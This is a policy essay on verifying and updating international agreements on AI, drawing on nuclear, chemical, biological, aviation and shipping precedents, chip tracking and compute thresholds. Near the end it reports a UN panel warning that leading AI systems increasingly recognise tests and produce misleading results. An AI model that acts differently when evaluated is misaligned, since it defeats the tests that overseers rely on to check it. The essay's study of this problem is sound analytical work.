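Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weak. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. A government that doesn't want limits can also use inspections as an excuse, so the internal Cold War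 records that Coe and Vaynman cite are better evidence than public statements would be.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, but some pairs are easier to tell apart than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The classification is based on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

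| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern satellites: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A US official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a plant, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Nuclear work is fairly isolated from other military work, so inspecting a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but saw that inspections would reassure Moscow.

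Modern satellites are just as hard to judge from outside, but they have many more uses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, since many ordinary spacecraft could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about other American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies without considering other influences, such as the balance of power. Their framework is better at identifying obstacles than at predicting whether a particular negotiation will succeed. Still, they expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and AI will be part of almost everything.

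They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although others could then respond only after the damage was done. Conduct can be hard to check too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that AI should not launch major strikes on its own. Neither government explained how this would work. To check the other's compliance, each would probably need to inspect its command systems, which a military would be extremely reluctant to open to a rival.

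### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The IAEA checks nuclear material through a system known as safeguards. A state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Until 1991 inspectors concentrated on declared material. They had regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, but after the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same site.

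The agency then began to look for what states had not declared. It made more use of intelligence from its members and took environmental samples, in which a few particles of dust can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing agreements. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, certain research, and factories that make sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining remains voluntary.

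Environmental sampling helps protect secrets because a swab can detect enrichment without showing how the equipment works. Managed access also lets states hide sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Brazil reached a similar compromise without joining the protocol. In 2004 it refused to give inspectors a full view of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the two sides agreed on another way to account for the material.

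None of this helps much when a state keeps inspectors out of a suspicious site. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection demanded by the International Atomic Energy Agency and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and accused the agency of paving the way for the attacks. Even if the inspections did not help the attackers, a state that expects another attack will accept much less openness, just when other countries want more.

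### Chemical inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover a much larger civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe note that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit plants that handle listed chemicals. Members can update the list.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Managed access also applies here. The state may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers, or limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they choose. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds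 something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which the accused country has no right to refuse. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a challenge in return. A 1998 US law also weakens the rule against refusal by letting the president block an inspection on national security grounds.

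An unused power might still deter cheating, but the record gives little reason for confidence. Syria submitted an incomplete declaration when it joined the convention in 2013, and even then other members relied on special investigations instead of requesting a challenge inspection. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's own staff can decide to make short-notice visits, so no government has to accuse another in public. A body for a new technology could also choose some sites at random, so that an inspection would not imply suspicion.

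### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without any inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Biology is hard to inspect because laboratories use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and a small quantity of a microbe can grow into a large one. A quick visit to a legitimate laboratory may not show whether it is also used for weapons work.

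Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch determined cheats but would endanger defence research and companies' secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it thought that detecting cheating would require more transparency than was safe. Other governments thought an imperfect protocol was better than none, so the failure reflects one powerful state's judgment of the trade-off and does not prove that a workable level of inspection was impossible.

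The parties tried again in December 2022 by creating a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it produced no verification agreement that year. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could help analysts compare trade records, publications and declarations and find odd patterns, but inspectors would still need access to suspicious laboratories.

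### What inspectors could check for AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that effective controls on earlier technologies mostly focused on physical assets. Most verification proposals for AI likewise start with the chips used to train frontier models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider uses of thousands of chips over several months. They divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

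1. Did the developer produce its models and outputs in the way it declared?
2. Do the models meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test?
3. Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
4. Are there data centres or scattered groups of chips that nobody has declared?

A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false training records but find only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will hide a data centre and face a 30 percent risk of discovery.

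| Subject | Inspectors could use now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory, sales and ownership records | Built-in security that a state holding the chip cannot defeat |
| Data centres | Site visits, satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers | Reliable ways to find small or hidden sites |
| Training runs | Company records and interviews with staff | Trusted sensors, network monitors and secure computers for checking samples |
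| Evaluations | Tests run with the developer's cooperation | Practical proof that the tested model is the one in use |

The inspection methods available now depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work if a government chose loyal staff and threatened the rest.

### Finding the chips

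New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored site.

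The chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million or so frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find only large data centres. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four below that size. A single test does not establish the limit of detection. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also try to hide a larger site.

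The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, but the satellite test could reliably detect only groups over 600 times that size. Even 1,000 H100s would be too few for the test to detect reliably, yet at 40 percent efficiency they could complete a training run at the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Checking compliance with such a low limit would therefore depend mainly on chip records and informants. A limit on only the largest training runs would be much easier to check, but it would miss dangerous models that need less computing power.

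### Checking the work without seeing it

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing, but companies and governments want to protect the code and data that would reveal this. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check without inspectors reading either. The developer would keep records of a training run, and inspectors would pick random segments to repeat on a secure computer that both sides trusted. The computer would report only whether the results matched. Inspectors would use meters on the original chips to check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.

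Sampling is good at detecting large violations. If 5 percent of a run's segments are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. This is one reason to use sampling on very large projects, where a violation that matters would probably use much of the computing.

Researchers are building parts of this system:

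- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an NVIDIA H200 chip during training, the serving of users and non-AI work, including training disguised as serving.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concentrates on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A digital fingerprint of the traffic would let inspectors notice later changes to the records without keeping the data themselves.
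- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that attach a "receipt" to each result, stating how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for a finished model.

Measuring a chip in a laboratory is very different from monitoring thousands of chips whose owner may want to deceive the inspectors. Cloud companies already sell chip security that protects each customer's data from other customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this security still falls well short of protecting against a hostile state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

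Inspectors also need to know that the model that passed a safety test is the one the company is using. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query, even for models with billions of parameters, which are small by frontier standards. The paper's alternative checks samples of the computation and needs much less computing power. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares other options. Secure hardware is fast, but its users must trust the manufacturer. Statistical checks that need little computing power give weaker guarantees.

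Even a perfect proof that a model got a certain score does not establish that the model is safe. Nuclear inspectors faced an easier problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from their warheads, without opening the missiles. AI has no comparable measure of harm that all experts accept.

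Limits on research, like those in the 2025 draft treaty, would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring is more practical because few people can currently advance the frontier, but that AI systems will probably take over much of the research. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Can AI escape the dead zone?

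*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is much more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. It concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they had to do so very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries.

The two conclusions are less contradictory than they seem. Vaynman and Volpe consider limits on military uses, which inspectors would have to distinguish from civilian ones. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. In 1946, Lilienthal's consultants similarly wanted to judge operations instead of motives.

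A limit on size does not stop inspections from exposing secrets, however. A large data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work. Hopes of inspecting one without exposing these secrets therefore rest largely on confidential methods that engineers have not yet built or tested against a determined opponent. Some of the early work on such methods is now international. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. Shared trust matters because neither country is likely to rely on a device that only the other has examined.

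An agreement may also become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so either could advance faster if it broke the agreement. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

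The dates depend on Gan's assumptions about the pace of progress and what each country values, so they are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes, and adding Coe and Vaynman's security requirement would make the problem harder. In the earlier numerical example, growing computing power would increase *G*, the gain from cheating, and so raise the floor. With the ceiling at 80 percent, no workable level would remain once *G* passed 8. Negotiators would need to improve their inspection methods during the pause just to preserve the agreement.

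### Why aviation keeps some reports confidential

Inspections look for things that people want to hide. Incident reporting relies on people to volunteer what they know, so it needs different rules.

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place. They reported it within their own company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

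The US aviation regulator started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident.

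Confidentiality can produce more information because people report more. In an invented example, staff witness 1,000 near misses a year and would report 400 of them confidentially, but only 50 if each report were published immediately under their name. A fault that causes 1 percent of the near misses would appear in about four confidential reports a year, but in only one named report every two years on average. If analysts need two reports to notice a pattern, they would have about a 91 percent chance of noticing it within a year with confidentiality and 9 percent without. The advantage is greatest for rare faults, which are also the hardest to find in other ways.

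The public gives up some oversight in return. Passengers cannot use the reports to compare airlines, and journalists may be unable to tell whether a company ignored a warning. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often something goes wrong. A regulator can also avoid questions about its own failures, which makes it harder to hold to account.

Aviation reduces these losses by treating near misses and accidents differently. NASA publishes many near-miss reports in a searchable database, without identifying details. After an accident, investigators normally publish a full account that names the airline and explains the causes.

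AI developers could follow the same division, reporting near misses confidentially and serious harm publicly. But removing names would protect them less than it protects pilots, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft while only a few companies train frontier models. A technical description could easily reveal which company was involved. The body receiving the reports might have to delay publishing some details until the developer had fixed the fault, with a deadline so that they were not kept secret permanently.

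The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 serves a narrower purpose. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would not create a shared record that other developers could learn from, and a third country affected by an incident might hear about it only if either government decided to tell it.

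## Can rules keep up with the technology?

Growing computing power can weaken an inspection agreement within a year or two, and other rules on emerging technologies become outdated in similar ways. A rule may be out of date when it takes effect because states took too long to create it, or it may start out well designed and then fall behind because states cannot revise it.

### How long states take to make a treaty

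The 1947 round of tariff negotiations took eight months, while the one that began in 1986 took 91. Cihon and colleagues count three years of negotiation for the Kyoto Protocol and another eight before it entered into force, though the actual total was slightly less, since talks began in 1995 and the protocol took effect in February 2005. While governments negotiate, leading states and companies can establish practices that are hard to undo.

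States can move much faster when they all want a treaty and it requires little of them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they negotiated a convention that obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so six months after the explosion.

We can compare these periods with the pace of AI by counting how many times a measure of AI progress doubles during each one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Their organisation, METR, which tests AI models, finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The United Nations scientific panel, relying on one study, gave a range of four to seven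 months.

| Time taken | Example | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nuclear accident warnings | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 91 months | Tariff round from 1986 | 25 | 13 |
| 11 years | Kyoto Protocol | 37 | 19 |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues. The eleven-year projection is hard to interpret, because 19 doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about 260 working years. In the top row, which is easier to believe, task length would nearly double, or more than triple, before even a very quick treaty entered into force.

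Task length is also an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more reliable than the task lengths. It changed by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from such tests with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated tasks were more than 30 times longer than those the companies' systems could reliably handle. But even if ability at real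 work doubled only once a year, it would double eleven times in the period Cihon and colleagues give for Kyoto.

Negotiators also have to wait for evidence. Governments need it to make good decisions but may get it too late to act on, a problem the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an evidence dilemma. According to the page introducing the panel's *Preliminary Report*, its next annual report will inform the UN dialogue in May 2027. At the rates above, task length doubles two or three times between annual reports, so the panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects.

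### Changing a treaty without starting again

Amending a treaty in the ordinary way repeats much of the work of making it. States adopt a change, then wait until enough of them have formally accepted it. According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency), governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none ever gained enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 states adopted a new convention that included them.

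The 1974 convention reversed the default through a procedure called tacit acceptance. Amendments to most of the technical annexes take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant shipping. The waiting period is normally two years, but a committee can shorten it to one. In practice, most amendments take effect within 18 to 24 months.

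Governments had good reasons to accept this procedure, since ships call at many ports and shipowners benefit from common rules, while countries with large fleets could still block a change by acting together. Changes to the maritime organisation's founding convention still follow a slower procedure, in which two-thirds of the members must accept each change. The Ratification of Maritime Conventions' *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993* (1993) records that one set of changes took from November 1993 to November 2002.

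The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further than the shipping rules, because a change can bind a state that voted against it. The protocol calls such a change an adjustment:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available substitutes and the costs, at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before they meet.
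3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.
4. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after official notice, without any new ratification.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996, except for essential uses.

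The parties' meeting in London in June 1990 allows an unusually clean comparison of the fast and slow procedures, because the same governments used both there. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the London adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months later. A separate amendment that added new chemicals needed ratification, so it did not take effect until August 1992 and bound only the states that had ratified it. The adjustments of December 1995 also took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

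States could accept being outvoted because adjustments only change the limits on chemicals they have already agreed to control. Adding new chemicals, such as HFCs in 2016, required a full amendment. Developing countries as a group could block a change, and so could the remaining countries as a group. A fund paid for by richer members helped with the costs, and large chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell.

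States have more freedom in aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the elected council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote and places them in annexes to the convention. A new standard takes effect after three months or more unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. A state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it but must notify the organisation, which tells the other members. Governments could accept the procedure because it never forces a standard on them, although the airlines of a state that ignores one can still lose access to other countries.

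The chemical weapons treaty lists chemicals in schedules, which determine much of what its inspectors check. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. A Soviet chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but Novichoks were still not on the schedules.

The treaty lets members change the schedules without ratification. If its executive council recommends a technical change and no member objects within 90 days, the change goes through. If one objects, the conference of all members decides. In November 2019 the conference added Novichoks and some related chemicals by consensus, and the additions took effect in June 2020. The update was possible partly because the chemicals had very little civilian use, so industry lost almost nothing. Britain had blamed Russia for the attack, which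 Russia denied. But the conference adopted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, so neither side had to accept a list written entirely by its opponents.

### A fast procedure that governments blocked

Tacit acceptance applies only after states have adopted a change, so it cannot resolve a dispute over whether to adopt one. In April 2025, members of the shipping agency approved a plan to set a fuel standard for ships and price their greenhouse gas emissions. They intended to add it to their pollution convention, in an annex that they can amend by tacit acceptance.

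Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the formal launch of the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework in 2025. That October, members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Before they met again, several delegations argued that mandatory payments did not belong in the annex meant to contain the framework, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Members then approved a weaker text, but on 4 December 2026 they deferred its adoption again, as World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) describes. Talks will continue in 2027.

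The shipping agency routinely updates safety rules but has been unable to adopt a carbon price, although it could use a similar procedure for both. Fast procedures work best when most states regard a change as technical, but states may disagree about which changes are technical. A country without large AI companies could see lowering a limit on AI training as a routine update, while the United States or China could see it as an attack on its industry.

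### What parliaments give up

When a treaty needs ratification, many national parliaments can examine and reject it. If later changes go through a fast procedure, parliaments approve the original treaty but then lose much of their control over what it requires. Government officials still vote on the changes at meetings, so parliaments lose more power than ministers do. Experts gain influence because their assessments affect which changes reach a vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that loses the vote has to comply or leave the protocol.

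In 2006 a US appeals court ruled on environmental campaigners' claim that American regulators had allowed more use of the pesticide methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to. The court refused to treat the parties' later decisions as law that American judges could enforce. Doing so, it reasoned, would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress might then have handed lawmaking power to an international body. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, but it shows that a quick international decision may have less force in domestic law than the parties expected.

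Voluntary codes are quicker still because they need no treaty, but they also reduce public control. Marchant and Wallach argued in Issues in Science and Technology that government oversight was too slow for emerging technologies and seemed to be getting slower, so some of the oversight would have to come from codes and industry standards. They accepted that such codes are generally unenforceable and lack the opportunities for public participation that ordinary regulation provides.

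A treaty can limit the loss by restricting how far a fast change may go. For example, members might let a council move a limit on AI training by up to a factor of ten but require ratification for anything larger. The waiting period also helps if governments must tell their parliaments about a proposed change in time to object.

### Expiry dates, reviews, opt-outs and general goals

Other devices keep a rule current by changing what happens if states do nothing, or by making the rule less dependent on details.

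| Device | How it helps | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends unless members renew it | Protection disappears if they cannot agree | New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement |
| Review clause | Members must reconsider the rule on set dates | They may meet and change nothing | Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text |
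| Opt-out | A majority can update the rule without waiting for everyone | The states that matter most may exempt themselves | Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and resumed whaling in 1993 |
| General goal | The rule covers inventions that its drafters did not foresee | States may disagree about what the goal requires | The chemical weapons treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon |

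Expiry dates put more pressure on governments than reviews do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 states without nuclear weapons used the decision on its future to obtain new promises on disarmament. The parties then extended it indefinitely, so later reviews gave those states much less leverage. Even so, expiry dates are better suited to reporting forms than to bans that rivals want to escape.

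Opt-outs work well where a state mainly harms itself by staying out, as in aviation, but badly for a technology that can cause harm everywhere, especially if the leading powers opt out.

General goals go out of date more slowly than specific rules. The OECD suggests that adaptable principles and guidelines may suit fast-moving technologies better. For example, the chemical weapons treaty already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon in 2018, before any Novichok was on the treaty's list of chemicals. The list still mattered because inspectors need to know which chemicals a country must declare. A general goal for AI, such as keeping models under human control, would need a similar list of tests or thresholds, and negotiators would have to keep updating it.

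### How a compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds apply a rule to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. Regulators like them because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. But the number is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

No international treaty in force uses a compute threshold. Several governments have adopted one, and their choices already differ.

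| Rule | Threshold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Reporting above 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act of 2024 | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ | Duties for these models began to apply in August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Safety duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ | Took effect in January 2026 |
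| US executive order of June 2026 | None; relies on classified tests of cyber capabilities | Developers take part voluntarily |

A fixed threshold for training computation misses increasingly capable models over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when the EU adopted its law would need about 10²⁴ two years later. DeepSeek-R1, which competed with leading models in early 2025, was already below the EU's threshold. The UN panel also attributes part of AI's recent progress to the extra computing that models use while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

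The same threshold can also become too strict for ordinary products. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford training runs above it, even for models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would spare those companies but let more dangerous models through, so no single threshold can solve both problems for long.

A slow procedure makes the drift much worse. If the computation needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that was at the threshold with 1/3ᵗ of the computation. The table applies this to the time between adoption and entry into force in five cases.

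| Procedure | Delay | Drift of a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, 2019 | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Montreal adjustments, 1990 and 1995 | 8 months | 2 times |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | 18 to 24 months | 5 to 9 times |
| Montreal amendment, 1990 | 25 months | 10 times |
| Founding convention of the shipping agency, 1993 | 9 years | 20,000 times |

Members would have to revise a threshold about every two years to keep it accurate to within a factor of ten. Any of the fast procedures could be quick enough for that, but only if negotiators agreed on each new number promptly. Members would have to revise the threshold every seven or eight months to keep it within a factor of two, and even a Montreal adjustment takes that long to enter into force.

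The EU built several of these devices into one law. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue against that classification. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. This power lasts five years at a time and renews unless the Parliament or the governments oppose it. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance, with an elected parliament among those who can object. A worldwide body has no such parliament, so its designers would have to give that role to national parliaments.

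The agreement could also schedule future reductions in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does. A limit on training computation could fall by two-thirds each year unless members voted to stop it. This would avoid annual negotiations, but the schedule could be wrong. If the computation needed actually fell by only half each year, the limit would be about 7.6 times too strict after five years.

Testing a model's capabilities directly would avoid much of the drift. But the UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so the tests will also need frequent revision. A compute threshold may therefore work best as a trigger for testing, with the developer's obligations based on the results. An outdated threshold would then subject some companies to unnecessary tests, and it could still leave a dangerous small model untested.

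### Would these procedures work for AI?

The strongest evidence that a procedure could tighten limits on frontier models would be a rule change that a leading AI power disliked but followed anyway. Updates that suit everyone, like most of those to shipping safety rules, are little help in judging this. Researchers could record when credible evidence first showed that a rule was missing dangerous models, when members changed the rule, and when developers changed their behaviour. If all this happened within a year or so, the procedure would be working. If members spent that year arguing over whether the change was technical, AI rules would look more like carbon pricing for shipping than like shipping safety rules.

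Domestic laws offer an early test of whether rules can keep up. California's law requires a state agency to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". If experts within one state cannot agree on a better measure, an international panel will probably struggle too. If they can, the legislature's response will show whether expert advice leads to timely change.

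Governments could also try tacit acceptance on something less contentious than a limit on training. The network of AI safety institutes could write a shared testing standard and revise it every six months, with each new version taking effect unless a third of the members objected. The members would need to record every institute that departed from the standard and every developer that refused the new tests, because a standard revised on time would still fail if it no longer applied to the leading models.

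## To whom does an international body answer?

Fast procedures for changing a treaty also move decisions further from voters. Officials of an international body get their authority through a chain of appointments and instructions, and a citizen who objects to what an inspector did has to work back through that whole chain.

| Link | Means of control | Where control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens to government | Elections | Few people vote on how a treaty body behaves, and many states hold no free elections |
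| Government to delegate | Instructions and recall | Ministers seldom follow technical meetings closely |
| Delegates to secretariat | Mandate, budget and choice of head | Each government is one of many, and the staff usually know more |
| Head to inspectors | Promotion and dismissal | A superior cannot easily check a judgement made on site |

If the people at each of these four links did what those above them wanted 80 percent of the time, a voter's wishes would survive the whole chain only 41 percent of the time. Each link would have to be about 95 percent reliable for the whole chain to reach 80 percent. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that popular control is already weak inside a modern state, where officials decide many things that nobody voted on. An international body adds more links, so popular control over it may exist in name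 only.

Parliaments can strengthen the early links in the chain of accountability. In Denmark, ministers must get a negotiating mandate from a parliamentary committee before important EU decisions. A parliament could require the same before votes in an AI or biotechnology body. But this would help only citizens whose own government has influence in that body.

### Those who grant power and those who live with it

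Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful to account. Officials answer to those who gave them their power under the delegation model, and to the people their decisions affect under the participation model.

An international body's accountability to the governments that delegate power to it can conflict with its accountability to the people it affects. Governments created the World Bank and pay for it, and the largest funders control its board. When its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, antagonised the US government, he had to leave, which is how delegation is supposed to work. But the Bank also says it wants to empower poor people, and it might make different loans if it answered to them rather than to the US Treasury.

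Participation is hard to organise because there is no worldwide public that can elect or dismiss anyone. It is also hard to say who counts as affected. Everyone who buys petrol has a stake in what OPEC, the oil exporters' group, decides, but few people think all those buyers should have a vote there.

Delegating to inspectors poses a particular difficulty because their duty sometimes requires them to resist the people who appointed them. Grant and Keohane distinguish agents, who should do what their principals want, from trustees, who should carry out the duties of an office. Inspectors, like judges, are trustees. A board should be able to punish an inspector who takes a bribe or ignores the rules, but not one who reports an unwelcome result.

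### Seven ways to hold a body to account

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Some would work better than others on an inspectorate for AI or biotechnology.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | How it would work on an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the body | Well: a director can dismiss an inspector who leaks secrets |
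| Supervisory | Member states | Strongly, but board members may themselves be under inspection |
| Fiscal | Funders | Strongly, but a budget cut can punish an honest finding |
| Legal | Courts | Badly, if the body has immunity and no tribunal of its own |
| Market | Investors and customers | Weakly, although insurers could stop relying on its certificates |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Well, if other laboratories can repeat its tests |
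| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Only as far as the body can publish what it does |

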